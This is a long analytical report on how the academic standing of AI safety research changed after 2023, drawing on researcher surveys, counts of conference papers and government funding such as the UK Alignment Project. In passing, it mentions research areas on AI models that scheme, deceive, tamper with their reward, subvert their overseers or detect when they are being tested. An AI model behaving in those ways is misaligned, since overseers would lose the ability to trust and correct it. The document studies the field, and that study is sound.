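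In 2016, 49% of the machine-learning researchers surveyed wanted society to prioritise AI safety research more. The share rose to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. In a January 2024 preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues concluded that developments since 2022 had "not substantially changed" this view.

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share wanting safety research prioritised more | 49% | 68% | 70% |
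| Mean probability that AI advances cause human extinction or similar | not asked | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| Mean probability that human inability to control AI causes it | not asked | 20.5% | 19.4% |
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of outdoing people at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

Only 263 people answered the priority question in 2022, compared with 1,329 a year later. Allowing only for sampling error, the true change could have been anything from a fall of about four points to a rise of about eight. That rules out a large shift but not a modest one. The 19-point rise between 2016 and 2022 is too large for sampling error to explain, even though only 167 people answered in 2016. It supports Krueger's recollection that opinion was moving before any famous person signed anything, although the rise could have happened at any time in those six years.

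The wording may also hide some change in opinion. Respondents compared the amount of safety research they wanted with the amount society was already doing. If that amount grew between mid-2022 and late 2023, a researcher who answered "more" both times wanted a larger total the second time.

The same respondents did change their minds about when human-level AI would arrive. The date by which they gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people moved 13 years closer in a single round, after moving by one year in the previous six years. So the surveys could detect a change of opinion. The typical researcher came to expect human-level AI sooner but did not become more worried about it, which is a bit surprising because a shorter timeline is what alarmed Bengio.

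### The extinction estimates

In both years, AI Impacts asked two questions about extinction, each to a different random group. The first was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean answer rose from 15.7% to 16.2%, and the median was 5% both times. The second was how likely people's inability to control AI was to cause the same outcome. The mean answer fell from 20.5% to 19.4%, and the median was 10% both times.

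These numbers are better for spotting changes than for estimating the risk. People asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave higher answers than people asked about extinction from AI advances in general, even though the first risk is part of the second and can't be more likely. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI, not forecasting, and that small wording changes affect the results.

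A flat average could still hide large changes in some researchers' views. If one researcher in twenty had changed their mind much as Bengio did, raising their estimate of the chance of extinction from 5% to 50%, the mean would have risen by just over two points. The survey would probably have missed that rise, because with only 149 answers to the first question in 2022, the margin of error on the change is nearly four points either way. AI Impacts also draws a new sample each time, so the survey can't detect individual changes in opposite directions that cancel out.

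On a related question, every respondent divided 100% between five possible long-run effects of human-level AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The clearest change was a fall in the mean probability of the worst outcome, from 14% to 9%. The share of respondents who gave it at least 10% also fell, from 48% to 38%, while the median was 5% in all three rounds. Nobody seems to have a good explanation for the fall, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the statements frightened researchers.

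The pause letter hadn't persuaded researchers either. When AI Impacts asked them in 2023 what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower speed than the current one and 38% chose a faster one. Only 5% chose "much slower".

### Who answered

Critics suspected the sample was skewed. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that the choice of venues left out the leading conferences on AI and ethics. She had ignored her own invitation because she doesn't usually reply to strangers who ask her to do more work, and she guessed that those who did reply would be more junior.

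She was right about that. Grace and colleagues compared samples of people who had and hadn't responded, and found that researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average invitee. This could matter a lot for academic standing, since senior people write the tenure letters and sit on the hiring committees. But the senior researchers who did answer had similar opinions:

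| Respondents in 2023 | Share giving at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 57.8% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 59.0% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 56.3% |
| Started their doctorate by 2003 | 54.7% |
| At least 20 years in their current field | 48.0% |

Researchers who had worked in the field longest were somewhat less worried, but nearly half of them still saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

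Worried people may also have been more likely to take part. AI Impacts has links to the safety community, and Open Philanthropy, a big funder of AI safety work, paid for part of the project. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, accepts that safety researchers are probably more likely to respond, but argues that there are too few of them to affect the results. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and people who said they had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5%. This last result is persuasive because people who have barely thought about a subject are unlikely to take a survey out of strong interest in it.

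A bias distorts a before-and-after comparison only if it changes between rounds. One possible source of such a change is the dropout rate, which fell from 27% of the people who began the survey in 2022 to 5% in 2023. If the people who gave up in 2022 were mostly unworried, the 2022 figures for concern are too high and hide a real increase by 2023. There is no direct evidence that those people were mostly unworried.

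### Important, but no more valuable to work on

AI Impacts also gave respondents a short summary of Stuart Russell's argument that with a highly advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". This is the core of the alignment problem. In 2023, 54% considered the problem at least very important, including 13% who put it among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI.

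The team then asked how valuable it was to work on the problem today, compared with other problems in AI. Respondents did not generally think it was more valuable, which was also the case in 2022.

This answer matters more for careers than any other in the survey. A professor can agree that dozens of problems are important, but a department with one post to fill has to compare a candidate who works on alignment with one who works on, say, robotics. A doctoral student makes a similar comparison when picking a thesis topic. If alignment is harder than other problems and no more valuable to work on, it is a poor choice for someone who needs eight main-track papers to become a professor.

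The two answers are compatible. A respondent might think the problem is serious but far off, and the question included the word "today". Or she might doubt that anyone knows how to make progress on it, or be content to leave it to others, as Bengio was before 2023.

The result can also be read as encouraging. A researcher who thinks alignment is as valuable to work on as other problems in AI is treating it as a normal research topic, which is progress since 2014, when most machine-learning academics regarded the field as fringe. But the statements can't have caused this view, because respondents already held it in the summer of 2022.

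### What people believe and what they will say

These surveys can't show that the 2023 statements had no effect, because they measured private belief. AI Impacts promised to anonymise the results, so respondents risked nothing by admitting they were worried. The organisers of the extinction-risk statement wanted to make the subject easier to discuss openly, which the surveys didn't measure.

In the invented community of 100 researchers described earlier, the number who openly said they were worried rose from five to 40 after the list of names appeared. An anonymous survey would have found 40% worried both before and after, even if the list had had no effect and the other 35 had stayed silent.

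To tell these cases apart, a survey would have to ask researchers about their colleagues: "What share of the researchers in your department do you think are seriously worried about extinction from AI?" The typical guess should have been about the same in 2022 and 2023 if the statements had no effect. If they led worried researchers to speak up, it should have started well below the true share and risen towards it, even though the true share stayed the same. It would also help to ask whether respondents would tell a hiring committee what they thought.

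Two questions in the AI Impacts surveys came fairly close to measuring the standing of AI safety research. One, in 2023, asked respondents how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher, but only about when human-level AI would arrive. The other, in both 2022 and 2023, asked how far "people's concerns" about future risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research. The share answering "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" fell from 59% in 2022 to 55% in 2023, a small move towards taking such concerns seriously. However, "people" could mean the general public as easily as other academics.

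A spring 2022 survey of researchers who worked on language provides a proper baseline for one branch of the field. Julian Michael, Samuel Bowman and colleagues asked respondents for their own opinions and for their predictions of how others would answer. Grace and colleagues report that 36% of the 327 respondents agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Repeating the survey in the same community today could show whether its members have become better at guessing each other's views. It would still be hard to separate the effect of the statements from that of ChatGPT, which also gave people a reason to discuss the subject.

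### Surveys since 2023

The AI Impacts figures date from October 2023, when the researchers surveyed had never used anything like the systems of 2026. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and said in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon", but they do not seem to have been published. As late as November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* compared the answers of 241 language models with those that 1,321 researchers had given in 2023.

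Researchers at University College London have since run a larger survey that appears to contradict the earlier ones. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024. They sorted answers to the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" into about fifty categories. Only 3% of respondents named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. O'Donovan and colleagues consider this a corrective to the attention that existential risk gets. They also criticise AI Impacts for asking researchers to put a probability on extinction, because they think this treats researchers as prophets and hides how uncertain they are.

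The results conflict less than the criticism suggests. A researcher can believe that there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening. The AI Impacts respondents seem to have felt this way, since 86% of them thought false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern. The 3% for existential risk also depends on how finely the London team divided the answers. Alignment and control (4%), superintelligent or sentient AI (2%) and human disempowerment (1%) were separate categories. Adding them to existential risk gives about 10%, or slightly less if some answers fell into more than one category. That is close to the figure for malicious use.

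The London survey had a lower response rate. The reported 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the responses in the final analysis came from only about 4% of the 99,516 researchers invited. The survey also has no earlier round, so it can't show whether views changed. But it is a useful reminder that most AI researchers aren't preoccupied with extinction. Only 9% of respondents thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's first report on the same data, found that respondents nevertheless considered it more important for society to debate the risks than the benefits.

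Other surveys have found similarly mixed feelings. A 2025 survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, as summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues, classed 41% as ambivalent, meaning that they saw both high risks and high benefits. Experts chosen for a study of risk sound more alarmed. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 out of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed, though the definition of catastrophe included financial losses above $100 billion, which is far short of extinction. The 25 leading researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were still divided over how dangerous it would be for AI to take over AI research.

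A better design would follow the same people over time. The Forecasting Research Institute now does this with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes among the main expert surveys. The panel's first results date from 2025, so it doesn't cover 2023.

### What researchers know about safety

Severin Field asked AI experts how much they know about safety research, which the larger surveys had left out. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), he emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and got 111 responses. Of the respondents, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

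Other answers in the same survey weaken this apparent endorsement. Of the respondents, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, and 42% that human-level AI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Field defined human-level AI as AI that does science better than the best human scientists. Some respondents must have agreed with one of these statements while also agreeing that researchers should be concerned. People often accept statements like that one, or "alignment is an important problem", without expecting to do anything about them.

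Many of the researchers didn't know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. Among the academics, 63% had at most heard of scalable oversight, and 70% had at most heard of instrumental convergence. Instrumental convergence is the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to protect itself and gain resources, because both help it reach the goal. Much of the case for expecting a catastrophe rests on this idea, so a good part of the field had an opinion about the danger without knowing one of the main arguments for it.

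Most of the academics Field surveyed knew what alignment was, and only 30% had at most heard the term. In early 2022, Vael Gates had found that 59% of the researchers in those interviews hadn't heard of it at all. The samples are small and differ in several ways, and people interested in safety may have been more willing to answer Field. But the wide gap suggests that alignment became much better known in those years, even though estimates of the danger hardly changed.

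Field suspects that scepticism often comes from unfamiliarity. Respondents who knew the safety concepts were more worried, but the correlations were weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated, for example, was around −0.23. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Field's own experiment doesn't support his theory. He gave each respondent one of four short texts, including a passage by Stuart Russell on alignment and a news article that didn't mention extinction, and respondents' opinions hardly changed whichever text they read. Only 87 respondents reached this stage, so he could have missed a small effect. Still, if a passage of Russell's argument makes so little difference to machine-learning researchers, it isn't surprising that a single sentence with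 no argument left the averages where they were.

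## What the leading conferences accept

Conference papers are better evidence of the field's standing than survey answers, because researchers' careers depend on publishing. By this measure, the field's standing has changed greatly since 2023.

The most thorough count is *Whose Safety?*, which Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro released in November 2026. They classified 69,290 main-track papers from ten conferences. Four of these cover machine learning in general (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI), three cover natural language processing (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL), and three small ones cover the ethics and social effects of AI.

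| Year | Papers accepted | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021 and 2022 | 16,935 | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The number of safety papers rose 38-fold between 2020 and 2025, but the conferences nearly tripled in size, so safety's share of papers rose 13-fold. At its 2020 share, safety would have had about 100 papers in 2025. The growth of the conferences explains most of the increase in AI ethics papers. Their number nearly quadrupled, from 318 to 1,213, but their share rose only from 4.6% to 6.0%. Safety overtook ethics in 2025.

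Silva and Oduro had no data on rejected papers, so the share isn't an acceptance rate. Reviewers may have become more welcoming to safety papers, or they may simply have received more of them. Even the second possibility would be good news for the field's standing, since few people spend a year on work they expect reviewers to reject.

### How Silva and Oduro counted

Silva and Oduro had a language model use each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: AI safety, AI ethics, the reliability and explanation of narrower systems, or everything else. Keyword searches work badly for this because in machine learning "alignment" can mean lining up two images and "bias" can be a purely statistical term. They told the model to choose safety or ethics when in doubt, which left 3,172 possible safety papers. Another version of the model, given much longer instructions, then scored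 how central safety was to each of these papers, from 1 (a side note) to 3 (the main goal). Silva and Oduro dropped every paper that scored 1 and kept the other 2,182.

Their narrow definition of safety covers research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They based it on safety researchers' agendas and on the frameworks in which leading AI companies say which risks would make them act. Work on tricking a chatbot counts as safety, but work on tricking an image classifier counts as reliability. Work on racial bias in a language model usually counts as ethics. Interpretability work counts as safety if it gives general insight into how models reason, even if it studies a toy model.

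To check the labels, the researchers ran samples of the papers through a second model from a different company. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics at all, but only 85% of the time on whether the concern was more than a side note. Cohen's kappa for the second question, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.46. It is much lower than the raw agreement because most papers pass this test, so two judges who passed papers at random at their usual rates would already agree about 72% of the time.

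A different statistic, which is better suited to such lopsided labels, gave 0.79. One author also read the 34 abstracts on which the models disagreed about this question, and agreed with the study's model on 29. That is reassuring, but she was the only person checking, and the project was her own.

The weak agreement casts more doubt on the size of the rise than on whether it happened. Silva and Oduro report that the share of papers passing the first stage was 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher than the final share every year. That would put the first-stage share at a little over 2% in 2020 and about 8% in 2025, a roughly fourfold rise instead of a thirteenfold one.

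*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many safety researchers publish, also counts safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. They made up 1.5% of the combined total in 2023, 4.2% in 2024, 6.1% in 2025 and 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which was still to come. This is only partly independent confirmation of the previous count, because both counts used models from the same family to sort papers into nearly the same four classes. But it adds a year to the series and shows the share still rising.

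### Which papers could the statements have influenced?

Researchers submit papers months before a conference meets, so many of the papers from 2023 were submitted before the statements came out. The dates below come from NeurIPS's *Call For Papers*, EMNLP's *Call for Papers*, ACL's *Call for Main Conference Papers* and the equivalent pages for ICML and ICLR.

| Conference in 2023 | Deadline for papers | What had already happened | Papers accepted |
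|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 28 September 2022 | Nothing relevant | 1,573 |
| ACL | 20 January 2023 | ChatGPT | 1,072 |
| ICML | 26 January 2023 | ChatGPT | 1,828 |
| NeurIPS | 17 May 2023 | ChatGPT, the pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google | 3,218 |
| EMNLP | 23 June 2023 | All of these and the extinction-risk statement | 1,046 |

Only EMNLP, with 12% of these papers, had a deadline after the extinction-risk statement, and it was just 24 days later. Hardly anyone plans, runs and writes up a project in that time. But an author can rewrite an abstract in an afternoon, and the models read only titles and abstracts. Someone already working on robustness could have started calling it safety once the word sounded respectable. That would still be a change in standing, even though the research stayed the same.

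The statements could therefore have had little effect on the 2023 figures. ICLR's next deadline, on 28 September 2023, was the first at a big machine-learning conference that left researchers a few months to react, and those papers appeared in 2024. Safety's share rose that year from 1.5% to 4.0%, the largest jump in the series.

The timing doesn't show whether Hinton and Bengio made the subject respectable, because one would expect the same timing if nobody had listened to them. ChatGPT came out six months before the extinction-risk statement, and researchers who took up the subject in the winter of 2022–23 would also have begun to publish in late 2023 and 2024.

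### Other reasons to work on safety

According to *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), ACL accepted 5 papers on large language models in 2022 and 447 in 2025, and during 2024 language models overtook reinforcement learning as the most common topic across five leading conferences. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*, describe similar shifts at 77 computer science conferences.

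Interest in the models' flaws grew faster still. *LLLMs* (2025) tracks research on the limitations of language models, a much wider category than safety. At ACL, such work rose to nearly 38% of all language-model papers in early 2024 and then settled at around 35%. People with a powerful and unreliable new technology wanted to know how it went wrong, even without warnings about extinction.

Some researchers also changed where they published. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) reports that the share of active language researchers' papers published at general machine-learning conferences rose from about 4% to 31% by 2025. This shift could have raised safety's share at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR without anyone changing topic. It can't explain much of the rise in Silva and Oduro's figures, because those also include the language conferences.

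Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, let people outside the big companies do safety research. Of the safety papers in *Whose Safety?*, 38% analyse a model's internal workings, which outside researchers can't do with ChatGPT. Meta began sharing the weights of its LLaMA models with researchers in February 2023, between the ICML and NeurIPS deadlines.

Alignment had also been commercially valuable since GPT-3. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, argue that applied alignment research helped make OpenAI and Anthropic prominent, and that commercial incentives increasingly shape what companies study. They think fear of extinction gave alignment and evaluation research their start, and that this fear and commercial incentives now both steer companies away from studying the harms of products already in use.

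Another part of the rise may come from the definition of safety research. Researchers were fooling image classifiers with subtly altered pictures long before ChatGPT, and Silva and Oduro count that work as reliability. Someone who switched from image classifiers to chatbots in 2023 appears in the figures as a new safety researcher, although her job is much the same.

### What reviewers let in

The papers' topics distinguish these explanations better than their dates do. If the statements had drawn people in directly, many of the new papers should be about AI systems that deceive their developers or escape their control. The papers should instead be about making chatbots behave well and finding out how they work if chatbots drew people in. *Whose Safety?* assigns each safety paper one main topic, and its results are much closer to the second pattern.

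| Main topic | Papers, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 |
| Red-teaming | 422 |
| Alignment training | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 |
| Safeguards | 124 |
| Scalable oversight | 113 |
| Scheming and deception | 14 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 |
| Control | 2 |
| Biological risk | 1 |

Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training make up 72% of the 2,182 papers. The last four topics in the table, which are closest to the warnings of 2023, account for 28 papers, or 1.3%. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could, for instance, help someone build a weapon. Control researchers look for ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to subvert the people in charge of it.

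The popular topics suit the way machine-learning reviewers judge work. For example, a red-teaming paper can report that an attack succeeds 80% of the time, and a defence paper can report that its defence reduces this to 5%. About 94% of the safety papers use automated metrics like these, compared with 69% of the ethics papers. Only about 1% include a study of people. Research on AI control is harder to justify to reviewers, because it defends against behaviour that models may not yet show outside experiments.

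The 28 papers are probably an undercount. A paper that uses interpretability to catch a model lying may be counted only as interpretability. Silva and Oduro also left out the conferences' separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where researchers might well publish a test for dangerous capabilities. The 113 papers on scalable oversight also address a central problem for people who worry about extinction. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* lists 101 papers on the same four topics, a higher count partly because it runs into 2026, but that is still very few, at 4.3% of its total.

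Much of the missing work appears elsewhere. According to the same post, a large part of safety research comes out as workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts. Some of it comes from companies, which can publish on their own websites. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, a large index of research, and had to collect them from the company's site.

It is hard to say how often these authors chose not to submit and how often reviewers rejected them. An employee of an AI company or a safety nonprofit needs a main-track paper less than a doctoral student does, and some of the topics are so new that few people had anything to submit before 2024. Either way, a student who wants to work on deception has few accepted papers to use as models and can't easily tell how reviewers will react to hers.

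Who writes the accepted safety papers has also changed. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* searched these papers for links to known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found such links in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019, and in 150 (16%) of the 954 from 2026 that had a readable full text. The search missed perhaps a tenth of the links, far too few to change this pattern. Most of the growth came from people outside the groups that had built the field, so it is hard to attribute to a few dedicated organisations becoming more productive.

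### How much depends on the definition

Counting the papers Silva and Oduro classify as ethics along with those they classify as safety comes closer to the broad definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend. Counted this way, the field's share rose from 5.1% in 2020 to 12.4% in 2025, a factor of just under 2.5. In the same data, the share for safety alone rose by a factor of 13.

Other broad counts show even less movement. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* counted 992 papers on "responsible AI" at leading conferences in 2023 and 1,278 in 2024, a rise of 29%. In the same year, Silva and Oduro's narrow count more than tripled, and their ten conferences grew by 35%. The two projects cover different conferences, but responsible AI may well have been no larger a share of the field in 2024 than in 2023.

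The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research project at Georgetown University, uses one of the broadest definitions of AI safety. According to *How we define AI safety*, ETO staff labelled articles by hand, and ETO then trained a classifier on the labels. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers published about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023. The yearly number grew by 312% over that period, but safety was still only about 2% of AI research, the same share as in the previous edition. ETO's newer *AI safety* figures show American safety output growing by just 66% between 2019 and 2024.

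Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller's definition in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* falls in between. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, including workshop papers, for 216 terms from AI safety and AI ethics. The search also matched irrelevant papers, so they used a language model to remove those whose main contribution was outside both fields. This left 2,874 papers that used only safety terms, 2,959 that used only ethics terms and 609 that used both.

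Researchers in this area agree fairly well about what AI ethics is, but not about what safety is. Silva and Oduro checked how their first stage had classified the papers that appear in both studies. They had put 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers under ethics, but only 27% of the safety papers under safety. Another 31% of the safety papers were under reliability, and 32% were in the class for everything else.

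Roytburg and Miller mainly studied who works with whom. They found that 83% of co-author links are within safety or within ethics, and they call this a schism. Some of their other results make the split look less deep. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used terms from both fields. Chains of up to five co-author links connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, which is less than the 21.5% expected by chance but more than the 15.0% of pairs within ethics. Their network leaves out everyone who works on neither subject, so it can't show whether safety researchers have grown closer to the rest of machine learning, which matters more for their standing than their relations with ethicists.

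In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue for the broad definition. They reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers found by 1 November 2023, before most of the recent growth. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as an AI tampering with its own reward, and only some of those papers discussed existential risk directly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the ordinary engineering tradition that made aircraft and medicines safer. They warn that presenting it mainly as a project to prevent extinction may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons and provoke resistance from those who doubt predictions of extinction.

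This result partly reflects how Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched. They looked for AI articles with words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" will bring in many papers about noisy data. They also left out online forums, which they acknowledge are central to some parts of the field. But their review shows that a large peer-reviewed literature existed before 2023, if this work counts as safety research, and that researchers could publish it without Hinton's endorsement.

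### Whose harms are left out

Silva and Oduro wanted to know whose suffering counts as a safety problem, not to measure the field's prestige, and they think the narrow definition gives a bad answer. They draw on the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he were humanity in general. In their view, the field of AI safety repeats this mistake by claiming to protect everyone while treating harm to Black people as "bias" and reserving the word "catastrophe" for dangers that would also reach the people who run the field.

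Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mention race in the abstract and none names Black communities. Across safety and ethics together, 254 papers focus on race, and 55% of these appeared at the three small ethics conferences, which publish only 2.5% of all the papers. Some of the papers on race concern harm done by safety measures. For example, researchers found that filters for toxic language can work badly for speakers of African American English, and they published this as ethics research.

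Silva and Oduro concede that the definition partly guarantees this result, because it classifies most work on social bias as ethics. They therefore also recorded which vocabulary each abstract used, however the paper was classified. Only 3 of the 254 race-focused papers described the racial harm in safety terms. This is good evidence that their authors don't think of themselves as doing safety research, or don't expect safety researchers to be interested.

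Another of their comparisons is less fair. They report that 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, against 78% of ethics papers, but they don't count a mention of catastrophic risk alone as harm to people. A paper motivated entirely by human extinction could therefore fall among the other 89%. Still, 37% of the safety abstracts describe no harm of any kind, which fits the suspicion that many authors were simply drawn to a good research problem.

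In the conference figures, safety doesn't appear to have pushed ethics out. Ethics grew slowly while safety grew fast, but ethics kept a share of roughly 5% to 7% of accepted papers throughout. About two thirds of ethics papers appeared at the machine-learning and language conferences.

### Tracks, prizes and citations

AAAI ran a special track on "safe and robust AI" in February 2023, with a deadline the previous summer, and one on AI alignment in 2025. ICLR's topic list for 2023 mentioned safety alongside fairness and privacy. Both the 2023 AAAI deadline and the ICLR list predate ChatGPT. Organisers were evidently willing to include the subject, at least in its more respectable forms, before any of the statements appeared.

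Safety papers later won prizes at these conferences. In 2024 ICML gave one of its ten best-paper awards to *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, an experiment on debate, in which two models argue before a less informed judge. In 2025 one of ICLR's three outstanding papers was *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, which showed that safety training mostly changes the first few words of a model's answer, so simple attacks can undo it. Two prizes are too few to show a trend, but the first is interesting because the idea of debate came from people worried about machines that know more than humans do.

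Citations are a weaker sign of change, because safety research was already well cited. In ETO's figures for 2018 to 2023, the average safety article had 28 citations and the average AI article 16. The earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, gave 33 and 16, so the lead existed before the statements and has since shrunk. Many new articles that nobody has had time to cite could explain the drop. The averages are also rough, because a few highly cited papers can raise them and ETO's broad definition includes much work that has little to do with the warnings of 2023.

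Companies receive much of this credit. Strauss and colleagues compared generative AI research by five AI companies and six leading American universities from 2020 to March 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability work than any of the universities, which included Stanford, MIT and Berkeley. The true gap is wider, because the data left out about 13,000 citations of OpenAI's best-known paper on training models to follow instructions. Others could use that paper's method to build their own chatbots, and could cite it without sharing any of the fears that had brought some alignment researchers into the field.

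## Government attention and research grants

Governments can raise a field's academic standing through official recognition and grants. Ministers give a field recognition when they hold summits on it, found institutes to study it and ask professors for advice. A researcher whose colleagues once thought her eccentric can then list a government appointment on her CV. A grant pays for students and frees some of the researcher's time, and promotion committees count it as an achievement because researchers compete for it. Recognition goes mostly to people who are already eminent. Grants can do more for the field's growth, since students had avoided AI safety partly because too few professors had the money to supervise them.

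### Bletchley and the safety institutes

In June 2023, about a week after the extinction-risk statement, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. The statement may have contributed to the decision, but the British government had already promised £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI in April.

Delegates met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration also mentioned problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent". Many machine-learning researchers hadn't known the term "alignment" in early 2022.

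Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute around the time of the summit, and Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea had their own by the end of 2024. The British institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. The institutes gave safety researchers a respectable employer outside the AI companies, although civil servants don't usually supervise doctoral students or vote on tenure.

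The British government also commissioned a review of the science at the summit, with Bengio as chair. An interim version of the review, the International AI Safety Report, came out in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The report summarises the evidence on the risks of general-purpose AI but does not recommend policies. About 30 countries nominated experts to its advisory panel.

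The report probably raised the field's standing among academics more than the declaration did, because academics, including some sceptics, wrote much of it. Arvind Narayanan, who had criticised the extinction-risk statement, was a senior adviser on the interim version, which described experts as divided over whether people could lose control of AI. A reviewer who read it could still think the danger remote, but would find it harder to say that no serious scientist studied the question.

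It is hard to know how much any of this changed academics' minds. AI Impacts' last published survey ran in October 2023, just before the summit, so it can't show the effect of anything governments did afterwards.

### The Alignment Project

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research, on 30 July 2025 with £15 million. It is the largest test of what public money can do for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* called it "yet another endorsement of the legitimacy" of the alignment problem.

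*The Alignment Project*, the UK government's original call for applications, invited research on how to stop an AI system from doing something that endangers collective security, even when it is trying to, and on how to design systems that don't try. These questions are much closer to the warnings of 2023 than most of what the conferences publish, and the first, the problem of control, has hardly appeared there.

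Universities, nonprofits and companies from any country could apply for grants of roughly £50,000 to £1 million. They had six weeks to submit an expression of interest. AISI then paired each shortlisted applicant with a member of its staff, who helped improve the proposal over about four weeks before outside experts assessed it.

The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in eight countries. New partners had brought the total funding to £27 million by the time the institute announced the awards in February 2026.

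At most 7.5% of applicants to the Alignment Project received funding, but 59% of the 101 shortlisted applicants who wrote full proposals did. The second figure is the fairer one to compare with the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds roughly a quarter of the proposals it receives, because an expression of interest takes much less work than an NSF proposal.

The average award was £450,000, or about $600,000, which is close to a typical NSF computer science grant. If the £27 million includes the £5 million of computing time that AISI offered at the launch, the average cash award was closer to £370,000. The ELLIS Institute (2026), a research institute in Tübingen, says its grant will pay five people to work full time for two years on whether models can detect when they are being tested.

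The spread of applicants across institutions is perhaps more impressive than their number. Some 800 applications came from 466 institutions, an average of fewer than two each. The world has nowhere near 466 organisations that specialise in AI safety, so most of the applications must have come from institutions where it is at most a minority interest.

Some of the money is private. OpenAI gave $7.5 million, about a fifth of the total, and the other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and several philanthropic funds. AISI also tests some of these companies' models. A professor who would hesitate to take OpenAI's money directly may be more willing to accept it through a British government body that chose her project by expert review.

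### Who received the grants

AISI wanted to attract newcomers, and said in its call that solving the problem would need people "who may have never considered this topic before". *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* says that AISI deliberately chose areas that safety researchers underrate. The 60 projects include work in mathematics, economics and cognitive science.

Nobody seems to have counted how many recipients are academics new to the subject. Announcements by AISI and several recipients' institutions describe eight of the projects and name twelve researchers, not counting the staff of LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit. These twelve give a rough idea of how common newcomers are among the recipients.

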